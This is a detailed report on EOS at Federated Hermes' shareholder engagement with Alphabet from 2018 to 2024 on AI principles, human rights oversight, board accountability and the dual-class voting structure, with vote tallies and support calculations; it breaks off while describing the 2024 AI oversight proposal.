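# EOS at Federated Hermes and Alphabet: shareholder engagement on AI oversight and board accountability, 2018 to 2026

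## What EOS does and why Alphabet's shareholders have limited power

EOS at Federated Hermes (EOS), called Hermes EOS until about 2020, is a stewardship service based in London. Stewardship means using shareholders' rights and influence to change how directors and managers run a company. EOS does this for large investors, mostly pension funds, by talking to the companies they invest in and advising the investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. It began engaging with Alphabet, Google's parent company, on AI in April 2018. In June of that year, Google published its AI Principles, commitments on developing and using AI (revised in 2025), and EOS has since pressed Alphabet to show how it applies them. EOS has also asked Alphabet to make its board accountable for harm that the company's technology may cause.

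EOS has little formal power over Alphabet. It owns no Alphabet shares and does not decide how its clients vote. The clients who own shares can be outvoted by two founders, who together hold more than half of the votes.

### Advice on other people's shares

The firm behind EOS began in 1983 as manager of the BT and Post Office pension funds. EOS was set up in 2004, after pension funds asked for help becoming more active owners, according to its *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026). Pension plans make up 61% of its clients, and sovereign wealth funds, foundations, insurers and similar bodies another 15%. Continental Europe accounts for 43% of clients, the United Kingdom for 27% and the United States for only 8%.

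At the end of 2025 these clients had about $2.4 trillion under EOS's advice (in one place EOS writes "over US$2.3tn"), up from $2.1 trillion in March of that year. The number is easy to misread. It covers bonds and money-market holdings as well as shares, spread over more than 25,000 holdings worldwide, so it is no measure of the clients' stake in Alphabet. EOS itself manages no investments, as it states in its compliance statement under the *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis* (2025). What it gives a client is a vote recommendation, advice on how to vote on one item at one meeting, and the client keeps full discretion over the vote. Some clients want recommendations based on their own voting policy and not on EOS's. (In its 2026 documents EOS mostly writes of "implementing" clients' policies.)

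In 2024 EOS issued recommendations for 14,701 meetings. It had 30 full-time engagement staff in March 2025, or roughly 490 meetings each, so it has to rely on set rules for most of the work. Institutional Shareholder Services, a large US proxy adviser, does the underlying research and applies the relevant policy to each ballot item. EOS's own staff review every item by hand at companies on a watchlist, which includes the 300 or so companies in its engagement programme and others where clients have large holdings. A recommendation against a director at a company as large and widely held as Alphabet is therefore unlikely to result from the rules alone, without staff review.

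### From a first meeting to a shareholder proposal

Engagement, in this trade, means dialogue with a company in pursuit of a stated change. EOS starts by setting an objective, and then tracks it through four milestones, which it describes in its *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026):

1. EOS raises its concern with the company at the appropriate level.
2. The company acknowledges the issue as a serious investor concern.
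3. The company develops a credible strategy, or sets stretching targets, to deal with it.
4. The company puts the strategy or measures into effect.

EOS prefers to communicate with the chair, the lead independent director or the chairs of board committees. It uses meetings, calls, letters and emails. In 2025 it pursued 1,361 objectives. About half advanced by at least one milestone, and 169 were completed.

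A milestone records what a company did after EOS made a request, but it does not show that the request caused the change. A company that had already planned the change would receive the same milestone. EOS asks companies to fact-check its case studies, which should catch errors of date and detail, but a company has little reason to dispute a flattering account of its own responsiveness. EOS also holds most of its conversations in private, arguing that directors speak more frankly that way, so outsiders can compare only the public request with the public result.

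EOS drops an objective when a company does not respond or disagrees and further effort no longer seems worthwhile, when the issue becomes less important, or when it decides to restart under a different objective. In one published example, which does not name the company but cites Amazon's proxy statement in a footnote, EOS asked in 2018 for reforms to executive pay. The company thought it unnecessary to set a minimum shareholding for its chief executive or to limit the pledging of shares, and EOS dropped the objective. But EOS says on its service page, *EOS Stewardship*, that almost half of its engagements have lasted more than nine years, so the length of its effort at Alphabet is not unusual.

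When private dialogue stalls, EOS can escalate. It may write to the board or ask to present to it, work with other investors, or speak at the annual meeting, normally after warning the company. It may also recommend votes against management. The last step in EOS's own escalation process is a shareholder proposal, a resolution that shareholders put on the ballot. Since EOS owns no shares, it can help a client file a proposal or publicly back one that somebody else has filed. This has become harder in the United States. In its *Public Engagement Report Q2 2026* (2026), EOS attributes the low number of votes in the 2026 season to regulatory changes, after which proponents withdrew or negotiated proposals and companies excluded others.

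EOS's *North America Vote Guidelines* (2025) set out how it chooses which directors to vote against. It looks for the "responsible director", the person it can most fairly hold accountable for a failing, by reading the committee charters, which define what each board committee must oversee. For a collective failing, it starts with the chair of the board or of the relevant committee. If that is not possible or appropriate, it moves on to other committee members, longest-serving first. If the charters are vague and no committee is assigned to oversee AI, an investor worried about AI has no obvious director to vote against.

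### Three classes of share

Alphabet has a multi-class share structure, meaning that different classes of its shares carry different voting rights. The figures below are as of 6 April 2026 and come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent out before its June meeting with the ballot items and the board's advice on each. The percentages are calculated from the share counts.

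| Class | Votes per share | Shares (billions) | Share of all shares | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (listed as GOOGL) | 1 | 5.82 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B (unlisted) | 10 | 0.84 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C (listed as GOOG) | 0 | 5.46 | 45.0% | 0% |

Larry Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin holds 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. Their voting shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet shares. Together with the other directors and executives, they hold 54.3% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder with a percentage stated in the proxy statement, has 2.5%.

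If Alphabet had only 100 shares, roughly 48 would be Class A, 7 Class B and 45 Class C. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share none, so there would be 118 votes in all. If the founders owned six of the seven Class B shares, they would have 60 votes, and everyone else, with 94 shares, would have 58. The founders would win by two votes even if every other shareholder voted against them.

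More generally, suppose one group holds only ten-vote shares and all other voting shares carry one vote each. If the group holds a fraction *x* of the voting shares, it has a majority of the votes when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* exceeds one eleventh (about 9%). If the company also has non-voting shares, the group needs an even smaller fraction of the company's total shares. Class C makes up 45% of Alphabet's shares, so one eleventh of the voting shares is only 5% of the total.

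Class C also protects the founders' position over time. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C stock, and at the 2026 meeting shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for this purpose. Because these shares carry no votes, issuing them dilutes every shareholder's claim on profits without reducing the founders' share of the vote. A founder who sold Class B shares would lose votes, because the shares convert to Class A when sold, but neither founder has to sell.

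### What EOS wants instead

EOS at Federated Hermes supports "one share, one vote" and discourages any departure from it. It encourages companies that already have unequal share classes to consider a sunset provision, a rule that ends the unequal rights on a set date or event. It also wants their independent directors to meet or write to the holders of the extra votes each year and ask them to agree to a sunset provision. EOS generally recommends opposing the responsible directors if a company discloses no sunset provision, no commitment to establish one and no good engagement with those holders.

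This test is milder than it first looks, because on the most natural reading a board could meet it by disclosing a serious conversation with the founders, even if the founders refused. EOS is also in effect asking independent directors to press Page and Brin, who hold 52.7% of the votes and can therefore decide whether those directors are re-elected. At Alphabet, the policy applies first to John Hennessy, who chairs both the board and its governance committee.

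Other investors have put the same demand on the ballot. At the 2026 meeting, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, with Mercy Investment Services, proposed that the board phase out unequal voting in favor of one vote per share, within seven years or another period it could justify. They argued that Page and Brin keep control even though they no longer run the company, and that insiders had used their ten-vote shares to create the non-voting class against the wishes of other shareholders.

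### The board's defence

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the capital structure shields managers from short-term pressure and lets them take large, calculated risks, currently on AI. It quoted the founders' letter from the 2004 stock-market flotation, in which they described a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons", and credited this stability with helping to make Alphabet one of the most successful companies in the world. The board also argued that shareholders already have safeguards: a majority of independent directors, an independent chair since 2018, annual elections for every seat, and a governance committee that reviews the risks of the capital structure. In its reply, the board did not mention a sunset provision or any talks with the founders about one.

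The first argument is somewhat persuasive. A company that had to please the market every quarter might well have spent less on research that took a decade to pay off, and Alphabet's net income of $132 billion in 2025 makes it hard to claim that shareholders have suffered financially. But the board did not compare Alphabet with a similar company whose shares carry equal votes, so Alphabet's success cannot show how much the voting structure contributed. On AI oversight, founders who do not have to fear the market could turn down a profitable but harmful use of their technology, but they could just as easily ignore investors who ask them to do so.

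The second argument is weaker, because most of the safeguards depend on elections that the founders control. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power at the meeting, and the board expects one who doesn't get it to offer to resign. Page and Brin have enough votes to secure that majority for any director they support.

### What a losing vote can still do

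Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, so even a majority would not bind the board. To pass at Alphabet, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present and entitled to vote, and abstentions count against it. A proposal that the founders oppose cannot reach that majority. Votes against directors have formal consequences, but in practice they too can only express disapproval.

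The official result understates support among independent shareholders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, reports 31.1% support for the equal-voting proposal. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the analysis assumes that every Class B share voted with the board and excludes them all, which gives estimated support of 96%. That is probably too high, because it also excludes the 8% of Class B shares that directors and executives do not own. Excluding only the votes of insiders (the founders, executives and directors), and assuming they all opposed the proposal, gives support of about 82% among the remaining voters. Both methods show an overwhelming majority. By the same calculation, a proposal that every insider opposed could have received at most about 38% of the total vote at the 2026 turnout, even if every other voter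 had backed it.

Low official percentages can also keep a proposal off later ballots. US rules let a company exclude a repeat proposal if its earlier support fell below a threshold, which starts at 5% and rises with repetition. Because the founders' votes are counted, a proposal at Alphabet needs roughly 13% of the independent vote to reach 5%.

When a proposal meets this requirement, the board responds in the proxy statement, and investors can hold it to what it says there about its oversight the following year. A company may also negotiate with the proponent beforehand to avoid a vote. EOS at Federated Hermes argues that a vote against management "sends a strong signal" because of the assets EOS represents, and that it can move a stalled dialogue along. This is plausible, though it is EOS's description of its own influence, and votes have had no visible effect on Alphabet's share structure.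 The equal-voting proposal received 30.6% in 2025 and 31.1% in 2026, and the board's position did not change. Equal voting would end the founders' control, but most of what EOS has asked of Alphabet on AI is for smaller changes, such as a published report or a new line in a committee charter, that would leave that control intact.

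## 2018 to 2020: from AI principles to a proposal for a human rights committee

EOS first raised AI with Alphabet in April 2018, building on earlier talks about data privacy. It asked how Google Search and YouTube chose which content to show people, and how the company kept those systems from infringing users' rights. Most public information about these early contacts comes from Hermes EOS's *Alphabet* (2020), a case study that EOS labels a marketing communication. Alphabet's filings support some of the case study and cast doubt on the rest.

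Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles in June 2018. Alphabet (2019) listed all seven in its proxy statement the following spring: social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific excellence, and availability for uses consistent with the principles. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or AI whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

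EOS had been in touch about AI for only two months by then, and it does not claim to have prompted the principles. Pressure from Google's employees is a more likely cause. That spring thousands of them signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a US military programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published the principles within days. The promise about weapons addressed the employees' complaint, whereas EOS had been asking about search results and videos.

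### Asking for proof

In October 2018 EOS met Google's assistant secretary, a senior member of the legal team, at the company's headquarters. EOS argued that Google should show how it applied its AI principles as well as publishing them. Investors who sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment have to report on how they apply them and are assessed, and EOS thought Google should do something similar. EOS raised the issue again on an investor call in December.

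This was a sensible request. Almost any product can be called socially beneficial until someone has to decide a particular case, so an investor learns much more from the decisions than from the principles.

EOS presents Google's January 2019 white paper on AI governance as a response to this request. The 30-page paper covered explicability, fairness, safety, collaboration between humans and AI, and legal liability. But EOS itself describes these as areas where Google needed to work with others, and a paper about open policy questions does not show how Google applied its principles to a real product. The case study omits Google's formal review of new projects, products and deals, which was closer to what EOS wanted. Google described this review in an update six months after it published the principles, and Alphabet told shareholders that the reviewers included senior executives, ethicists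 and human rights specialists.

In March 2019 Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on AI ethics, and dissolved it about ten days later. EOS blames conflicts among the council's members. A shareholder proposal printed in Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020) suggests a different cause, quoting a news report that more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove one member over alleged anti-trans and anti-immigrant views. Both accounts may be true, but if the petition was decisive, employees got a result in days, while EOS was still waiting for a full answer to a question it had asked the previous October.

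After the council collapsed, EOS wrote to the board chair, John Hennessy, with its concerns about how the company managed AI ethics. It asked him to share the letter with the other directors before the annual meeting in June.

### EOS's paper on responsible AI

In April 2019 Chow, Frame and colleagues (2019), in *Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance*, set out what EOS expected of companies in any sector that used AI. Christine Chow, the lead author, also led the engagement with Alphabet. The paper has six principles:

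- Trust: companies should teach users about their data rights and give them real control over their data.
- Transparency: companies should disclose how they track people, and tell users when they use personal data to score or screen them.
- Action: companies should make all reasonable efforts to avoid unintended consequences, such as bias that leads to discrimination.
- Integrity: companies should not manipulate users, for example through designs that encourage addiction.
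- Accountability: companies should establish who answers for an AI system, check their suppliers, and build systems that others can audit.
- Safety: companies should put human safety ahead of profit and revenue.

The paper offers two ways to turn these into questions for a company. The first covers business risks: regulation, suppliers and other counterparties, cybersecurity, intellectual property rights, and operational failures. The second is for conversations with technical specialists and follows the data through the system. An investor asks about bias in the input, the process, and then the outcomes, and finally asks whether the company can explain the results and who oversees them.

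Chow and colleagues distinguish outputs from outcomes with the example of a lender that uses US zip codes to judge creditworthiness. The output is a lending recommendation, and the outcome may be unfair lending by ethnicity, because zip codes often follow segregated neighbourhoods. A company that tested only whether its model ran as designed could miss this unfairness. The same distinction applies to YouTube, where the output is a recommended video and the outcome may be a viewer who sees more and more extreme material.

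The framework helps investors decide what to ask a company, but it is much less useful for deciding when to be satisfied, because the principles set no thresholds and wording such as "where possible" leaves companies plenty of discretion. The paper encourages boards to take responsibility for AI, but its accountability principle is mostly about management systems. EOS soon became more specific in its engagement with Alphabet.

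### The 2019 annual meeting

Two days before the meeting of 19 June 2019, Hermes EOS (2019) published its requests:

- a board committee to oversee societal risk
- a formal system for employees, contract developers and test users to give feedback on AI
- regular reporting on how reviewing violent or disturbing content affected the people who did it, with enough psychological and financial support for them
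- new directors with experience in statistical analysis, neuroscience and social sciences.

EOS's clients then had over $5.7 billion invested in Alphabet, which was less than 1% of the company's market value.

The first request was already on the ballot as a shareholder proposal, which EOS supported. Under the proposal, independent directors with relevant experience would review the potential societal consequences of Alphabet's products, "above and beyond legal and regulatory matters", and offer guidance on strategic decisions. The board replied that its existing committees already did this. The audit committee, for example, had considered content quality and election interference, so a new committee would mean "a duplication of efforts".

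EOS agreed that the audit committee had this job but objected because it considered the committee fully occupied with audit matters and doubted that it had time for other serious risks. EOS gave no evidence about the workload, but Alphabet's filings give its view some support. The committee had three members. Its chair, Ann Mather, also chaired the audit committees of Netflix and Arista Networks, and another member, Roger Ferguson, was running TIAA, a major financial services company.

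Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019) reports that the proposal lost, with 57.8 million votes for and 598.1 million against, or 8.8% support. If insiders held about as many votes as they did a year later and cast them all against the proposal, roughly 23% of the independent vote supported it.

EOS also spoke in the question session and reports that the company acknowledged its concerns and pointed to progress on AI governance. EOS was one of many critics. According to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019), investors were preparing to present eleven proposals that day. Alphabet employees also used the meeting to question executives, as Abril reported in *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting* (2019).

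The smaller requests also made little progress. In its 2020 case study, Hermes EOS notes that Google encouraged freelance developers to join discussions of unfair bias, and describes this as in line with its request for a feedback system. This overstates the match, since EOS had asked for a formal system that included employees. The case study reports no change for content reviewers. The only director who joined between the 2019 and 2020 meetings, Frances Arnold, was a Nobel Prize-winning chemical engineer, whose field was not among those EOS had named.

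### The human rights proposal of 2020

For the next meeting, EOS helped file a proposal. According to a footnote in NEI Investments' *Alphabet Investors Celebrate Results of Shareholder Resolution* (2020), the formal filer was Hermes Investment Management, a fund manager in the same group, because EOS owns no shares. The other lead filers were NEI Investments of Toronto, Robeco of the Netherlands, and The Sustainability Group of Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge in Boston. Another 15 investment firms co-filed. The effort was part of a wider campaign, and Proxy Preview's *Alphabet / Google Needs Board Oversight Committee On Human Rights*, an article Chow co-wrote, describes it as a priority of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network with 170 members.

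The filers asked for a Human Rights Risk Oversight Committee of independent directors with relevant experience. It would review how Alphabet managed the effects of its products on human rights, monitor how far the company met its international responsibilities, and advise on strategic decisions. The filers left the board to decide whether to add a panel of outside experts, publish a charter or issue periodic reports. Their two main examples of the risks were surveillance through the collection of sensitive data, and algorithms that reinforce discrimination or spread disinformation and hate speech.

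Much of this repeated the 2019 proposal, but the change from "societal" to "human rights" risk made the request firmer. There is no agreed standard for a company's effect on society, but there is one for human rights, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to identify, prevent and mitigate the most severe risks to people. Alphabet said it was committed to upholding them, so investors could hold it to a standard it had accepted.

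The board again said a new committee would duplicate existing efforts, but this time it could point to more oversight already in place. Senior managers gave the board quarterly updates on relevant human rights issues. Reviews under the AI Principles included human rights impact assessments, which study how a product affects people's rights, where Google thought them appropriate. Google commissioned one in 2019 for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces, and published a summary. The board said this assessment was essential in shaping what the tool could do and the policies around it.

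That is decent evidence of work by management on at least one product, but it does little to answer the filers' complaint, which was about the board. In the same document, Alphabet listed the risks that the full board and each committee oversaw. Data privacy was on the audit committee's list, but human rights was not on any of the lists. The board did say that the audit committee had "considered topics related to human rights", which is not the same as being accountable for them.

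### Was it really 45% of the independent vote?

The proposal received 16% support on 3 June 2020. NEI Investments said this was roughly 45% of the independent vote, because executives and directors controlled about 53% of the voting power. EOS repeated the figure in its case study.

The announcement did not show the calculation, and the obvious one gives a lower answer. If every shareholder had voted, outsiders would have cast 47% of the votes, and 16 ÷ 47 is only 34%. To reach 45%, one has to allow for the shareholders who did not vote. If all the insiders vote and all oppose the proposal, then:

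independent support = support ÷ (1 − insider share ÷ turnout)

Here "support" is the percentage of votes cast that were in favour, and "insider share" is the insiders' percentage of all possible votes. When turnout is below 100%, insiders make up more of the votes cast, so the same official result implies more support among other shareholders. With 16% support and a 53% insider share, the formula gives 45% support among other shareholders if turnout was about 82%.

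It was. The table combines the results in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020) with the share counts in the 2020 proxy statement.

| | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|
| All votes that existed | 764.1 |
| For the proposal | 102.4 |
| Against the proposal | 527.2 |
| Total for and against (82.4% turnout) | 629.5 |
| Held by executives and directors | 403.0 |
| Cast by everyone else | 226.5 |

Dividing 102.4 by 226.5 gives 45.2%, which supports the filers' estimate. The total excludes abstentions, but including them would lower the result only to 44.8%.

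The 45% figure assumes that every insider voted against the proposal, but Alphabet does not disclose how individuals voted. If some insiders did not vote or supported the proposal, outside support would be lower, so 45% is the most the filers could claim.

EOS went further and said that support rose above 50% if the shares of Eric Schmidt, the former chair and chief executive, were also excluded. The arithmetic is right (it comes to about 55%), but this exclusion is harder to defend. Schmidt had left the board, so he was an outside shareholder by then, and excluding him assumes that he too voted against. He and the insiders may not have voted as one bloc. On the equal-voting proposal at the same meeting, only 431 million votes went against, fewer than the 442 million that he and the insiders held between them according to the proxy statement. Unless Schmidt's holding had shrunk since his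 last disclosure, some of that group did not vote with the board.

Even 45% is high for a proposal of this kind and nearly double the rough estimate for 2019, but it means that most outside shareholders who voted for or against the committee rejected it. By the same method, about 88% of them backed equal voting rights that day, so many investors who were willing to oppose the founders on voting rights did not want this committee.

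### The new charter and who can take credit for it

In November 2020 Alphabet turned its audit committee into an Audit and Compliance Committee with a longer charter. In his letter to shareholders the following spring, published in the proxy statement (Alphabet, 2021), Hennessy listed the committee's new areas of oversight: strategy and financial reporting, competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability. EOS's case study groups data privacy with these new areas, but Hennessy described it as an existing responsibility, and the 2020 proxy statement supports his description.

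EOS listed all this under "Changes at the company", along with two other reforms. Alphabet's governance committee would review the membership of board committees every year and their chairs every three years, and would consider candidates of different genders and from underrepresented ethnic groups for new board seats. EOS said Alphabet was taking concrete action to improve governance for the first time.

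Alphabet had agreed to much of it to settle a set of lawsuits, which the case study does not mention. From January 2019, other shareholders had sued directors and officers over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020) required Alphabet to rename the audit committee and to make its responsibility for legal and regulatory compliance explicit in the charter. It also includes the reviews of committee members and chairs, in wording very close to EOS's, and describes the approach to board candidates as an existing practice that Alphabet would maintain. The two sides had signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 April 2020, six weeks before the vote on the human rights proposal. The settlement became public in September, when *Alphabet to fund $310 million diversity initiative to settle sexual misconduct lawsuit* (Abril, 2020) reported it.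 The lawsuits are enough to explain these reforms, although EOS may well have wanted them too.

But the settlement's terms for the committee include neither human rights nor sustainability. The board added human rights to the charter five months after a proposal on that subject had won close to half of the independent vote. Around the same time, it adopted majority voting for directors, which a losing proposal with 29% official support had requested in June. The board therefore seems to have been willing to act on proposals it had defeated. This is the best evidence of investor influence in the period, but it is circumstantial, and adding human rights took little extra work because the lawyers had to rewrite the charter anyway.

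EOS would also have to share any credit with the other 18 firms behind the proposal and with other investors. Morningstar's *Human rights on the ballot at Google* (2020) counts three proposals related to human rights on the 2020 ballot, and traces the pressure back to a group of more than 80 institutional investors in November 2019. EOS had asked for better board oversight before then and co-led the filing, so it can reasonably claim a part in getting human rights into the charter, but probably not much more.

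EOS was right to say only that the new charter came "closer to meeting our request". EOS had asked for a separate committee with relevant expertise, but Alphabet gave the work to the committee that EOS had called too busy the year before. The settlement had also given that committee four extra meetings a year on legal and regulatory compliance. The filers had wanted a review that went beyond legal matters and guided strategic decisions, and EOS still saw no demonstrable board oversight of strategic decisions that significantly affected human rights. The charter wording later quoted in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) lists ten kinds of risk, including "civil and human rights" but not AI.

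The change did help EOS in one practical way, because a named committee was now responsible for human rights and shareholders could vote against its chair.

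## 2021 to 2024: digital rights and votes on directors

EOS opposed several Alphabet directors in the years after the charter changed, but the reasons given in one client's published vote records were pay, independence and general performance, not AI or human rights. EOS instead pursued AI through a set of principles, a letter to the company, and support for other investors' proposals.

### The Digital Rights Principles

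In April 2022 EOS set out what it expected of technology companies in Federated Hermes' *EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022), which define digital rights as "human rights specific to digital products and services". There are 13 principles under three headings:

- Privacy: companies should obtain real consent before they collect data, challenge overbroad government requests for information about users, protect their systems from attack, and use facial recognition responsibly.
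- Freedom of expression: companies should resist unlawful censorship, publish clear rules on content, report on how they enforce them, and let users appeal.
- Harm to society: companies should govern AI properly, put children first, protect workers and communities in their supply chains, and help more people get online.

On AI, EOS wanted companies to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain how the algorithms work, and let users decide whether algorithms shape what they see. The explanation should cover what a system optimises for and which variables it takes into account. For YouTube, this would mean telling the public whether its recommendation system optimises for viewing time or something else, and letting viewers turn it off.

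These requests are easier to check than most of those in EOS's 2019 paper, because anyone can see whether a company has disclosed what its algorithm optimises for and what share of its revenue comes from underage users. The principles are less specific about boards than EOS had already been with Alphabet. They call for "robust governance and policies" over AI without specifying which directors should be responsible, and rely on the 2019 paper for the full framework.

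EOS twice used Alphabet as an example of good practice, for adding videos and images to its written privacy policies and for publishing data on requests to restrict content. Its example for AI was Twitter, which had invited outsiders to look for bias in its algorithms. In late 2023 Federated Hermes (2023) added an expectation that companies plan for any job losses caused by AI, for instance by retraining staff.

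### The letter and the civil rights audit

EOS sent the principles to technology and social media companies in 2022, with specific requests for the largest. *Investor dissension mounts as temperatures rise* (Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty, 2023), EOS's review of the 2023 voting season, lists three requests in the letter to Alphabet: to improve its child safety practices, to show that it followed its own content moderation policies, and to conduct a civil rights audit covering both its workforce and racial bias in its AI algorithms.

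The audit is the best test of influence in these years, because Alphabet's board first opposed the idea and the company then went ahead with it. AllianceBernstein's *Alphabet Inc* (2022), a fund manager's record of its votes, shows a proposal for a third-party racial equity audit on the ballot of 1 June 2022, with the board against it. By the following June Alphabet had released an audit by an outside party. EOS had backed proposals of this kind in 2021 and 2022, and counts itself among their earliest supporters. (It makes this claim about Alphabet and Citigroup together, so it does not establish that Alphabet faced such a proposal in both years.)

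A reversal within about a year suggests that investors had some effect, but EOS's share of it is unclear. Citigroup also released an audit, and Apple was conducting one after a similar proposal in 2022, so a broad campaign across large US companies explains the change better than one letter to Alphabet. AllianceBernstein also voted for the proposal. EOS's own claim is fairly modest. It wanted to build momentum and signal mainstream investor support, and it considers that goal largely achieved.

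The audit is much weaker evidence on AI. Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty call it "meaningful" and want better audits from companies generally, but they do not report whether Alphabet's audit examined racial bias in algorithms, the only part of the request that concerned AI. An audit confined to hiring and promotion, for example, would have met the workforce half of EOS's request without covering algorithms.

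EOS reports no change at Alphabet on the other two requests. The next year's ballot included related proposals on advertising and YouTube.

### The 2023 meeting

On 2 June 2023, shareholders voted on 13 proposals from the proxy statement. The percentages below exclude abstentions and come from the vote counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

| Shareholder proposal | Votes for (millions) | Support |
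|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights | 3,943 | 30.8% |
| Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 2,281 | 18.0% |
| Report on whether YouTube's policies align with legislation | 2,301 | 18.0% |
| Disclosures about algorithms | 2,178 | 17.0% |
| Performance review of the Audit and Compliance Committee | 1,070 | 8.4% |

Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty report 19% support for the advertising proposal, 18% for the YouTube proposal and 31% for equal voting. The advertising figure is one percentage point too high, but they are right that the advertising and YouTube proposals had the most support after equal voting. They add that the US Surgeon General's warning about social media and young people's mental health, issued days before the meeting, increased attention to child safety.

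EOS does not give its advice on each item in that review. The closest substitute is *Q2 2023 Hermes Voting Disclosure* (2023), in which the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, a state fund that used EOS, published its votes. Clients can depart from EOS's advice, but some of the fund's explanations refer to EOS's pay principles, and its votes on Alphabet's pay match EOS's published advice.

The fund voted for all five proposals in the table. The proposal on algorithms was probably the closest to EOS's principles on AI, and the one on the committee concerned the body that had taken on responsibility for human rights in 2020. But the fund sided with the board against another digital rights proposal, for a report on reproductive rights and data privacy, which received 7% support.

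EOS also recommended votes against executive pay and against the chair of the compensation committee, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Irish fund gave "Excessive CEO pay" as its reason for opposing the pay proposal. EOS opposed 52% of such proposals across North America that season, mostly because of the size and design of pay packages. About 24% of votes at Alphabet went against the pay proposal. Shareholders also chose how often to hold this vote, with 8.9 billion votes for every three years and 3.9 billion for every year. The fund had wanted an annual vote. Without one, investors who objected to pay in 2024 or 2025 would have to vote against directors.

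### Which directors EOS's client opposed, and why

The Ireland Strategic Investment Fund's records give reasons for its votes on Alphabet's directors in 2021 and 2023. Its *Hermes Voting Disclosure Q2 2021* (2021) identifies the directors only by their letters on the ballot. The 2023 disclosure does the same, but Alphabet's results for that year list their names.

| Year | Director | Reasons for the vote against |
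|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1d | Overall performance; lack of independence |
| 2021 | 1f | Performance of the pay committee; possible conflicts of interest; too many other commitments |
| 2021 | 1h | Overall performance; protecting shareholder value; too many other commitments |
| 2021 | 1j | Performance of the pay committee; possible conflicts of interest |
| 2023 | John Doerr | Overall performance |
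| 2023 | Ann Mather | Overall performance |
| 2023 | Robin Washington | Performance of the pay committee |

Three of the seven votes were explicitly about pay. For the other four, the fund cited "overall performance", which could cover almost anything. Mather had chaired the audit committee in 2019, when EOS thought it too busy to oversee societal risk, so dissatisfaction with oversight may have played a part in the vote against her. But the fund gave the same reason for its vote against Doerr, and it could be more specific. Nine days earlier it had opposed an Amazon director because of "Concerns about human rights".

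In 2023 the fund backed the equal-voting proposal, but it also did not use its director votes to protest against Alphabet's share structure. It supported John Hennessy, the board chair, who would be the first director to oppose under EOS's present policy on unequal voting. Other investors opposed him. AllianceBernstein's *Alphabet Inc* (2023) records votes against Hennessy and Frances Arnold, another member of the governance committee, because the company had no sunset provision. Railpen (2023), which manages pensions for UK railway workers, announced that it would oppose the same two directors. It partly blamed unequal voting rights for Alphabet's approach to shareholders, and understood from other investors that they also had difficulty engaging with the company.

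Hennessy had 15.8% of votes cast against him, the most of any director, followed by Arnold with 10.5%. Among the three directors the Irish fund opposed, Mather had 9.2% against, Doerr 6.4% and Washington 6.3%. All were re-elected.

Less information is available for 2022 and 2024. Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty mention EOS's support for civil rights audits in 2022 but not its advice on Alphabet's directors that year. For 2024, EOS's stated policy gives grounds for opposing directors but does not show whether it opposed any at Alphabet.

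### The human rights voting policy

EOS had a more direct way to penalise directors from 2023, when it first applied a revised voting policy on human rights. The policy works in three steps:

1. EOS draws up a watchlist of companies that score poorly on credible outside human rights benchmarks or have been involved in serious controversies.
2. It warns a company on the list, unless it has already done so.
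3. If the company does not improve enough by the following year, EOS considers recommending votes against directors.

In the first year EOS warned Lockheed Martin, Broadcom, Commerzbank and TotalEnergies. It recommended votes against directors at Tesla, Amazon and the Chinese steel company Inner Mongolia Baotou Steel Union. Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty do not name Alphabet in either group, and the Irish fund did not cite human rights as a reason for its Alphabet votes. EOS therefore probably did not use the policy against Alphabet's directors in 2023. It could still have warned the company privately, in which case a vote against a director might have followed in 2024.

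The policy may also work poorly for a company like Alphabet. EOS does not name its benchmarks in the review, but Federated Hermes (2022) had supported the Ranking Digital Rights index, which assesses 26 large digital platforms and telecoms companies on their commitments and policies affecting privacy and expression. A company that publishes a lot about its policies can score well on such an index even if its products cause harm. EOS would then have to rely on the other test, serious controversy, which depends more on its own judgment.

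EOS kept the policy in 2024. In its annual review for Hostplus, an Australian pension fund, EOS says it considers opposing directors when a company fails to remedy material breaches of the UN's human rights principles or underperforms on benchmarks.

### AI on the 2024 ballot

Three shareholder proposals at Alphabet's meeting on 7 June 2024 were about AI, as listed in Moomoo's *8-K* (2024), a summary of Alphabet's filing on the results. They covered board oversight and the AI Principles, misinformation from generative AI, and the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising. Alphabet (2024) advised shareholders to reject every shareholder proposal on the ballot, and all of them failed.

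The oversight proposal came closest to what EOS had wanted since 2018. It was a request for the board to amend the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter, making the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully implemented the AI Principles. The charter already covered civil and human rights but not AI, so the amendment would have given investors a director to hold responsible for AI oversight.

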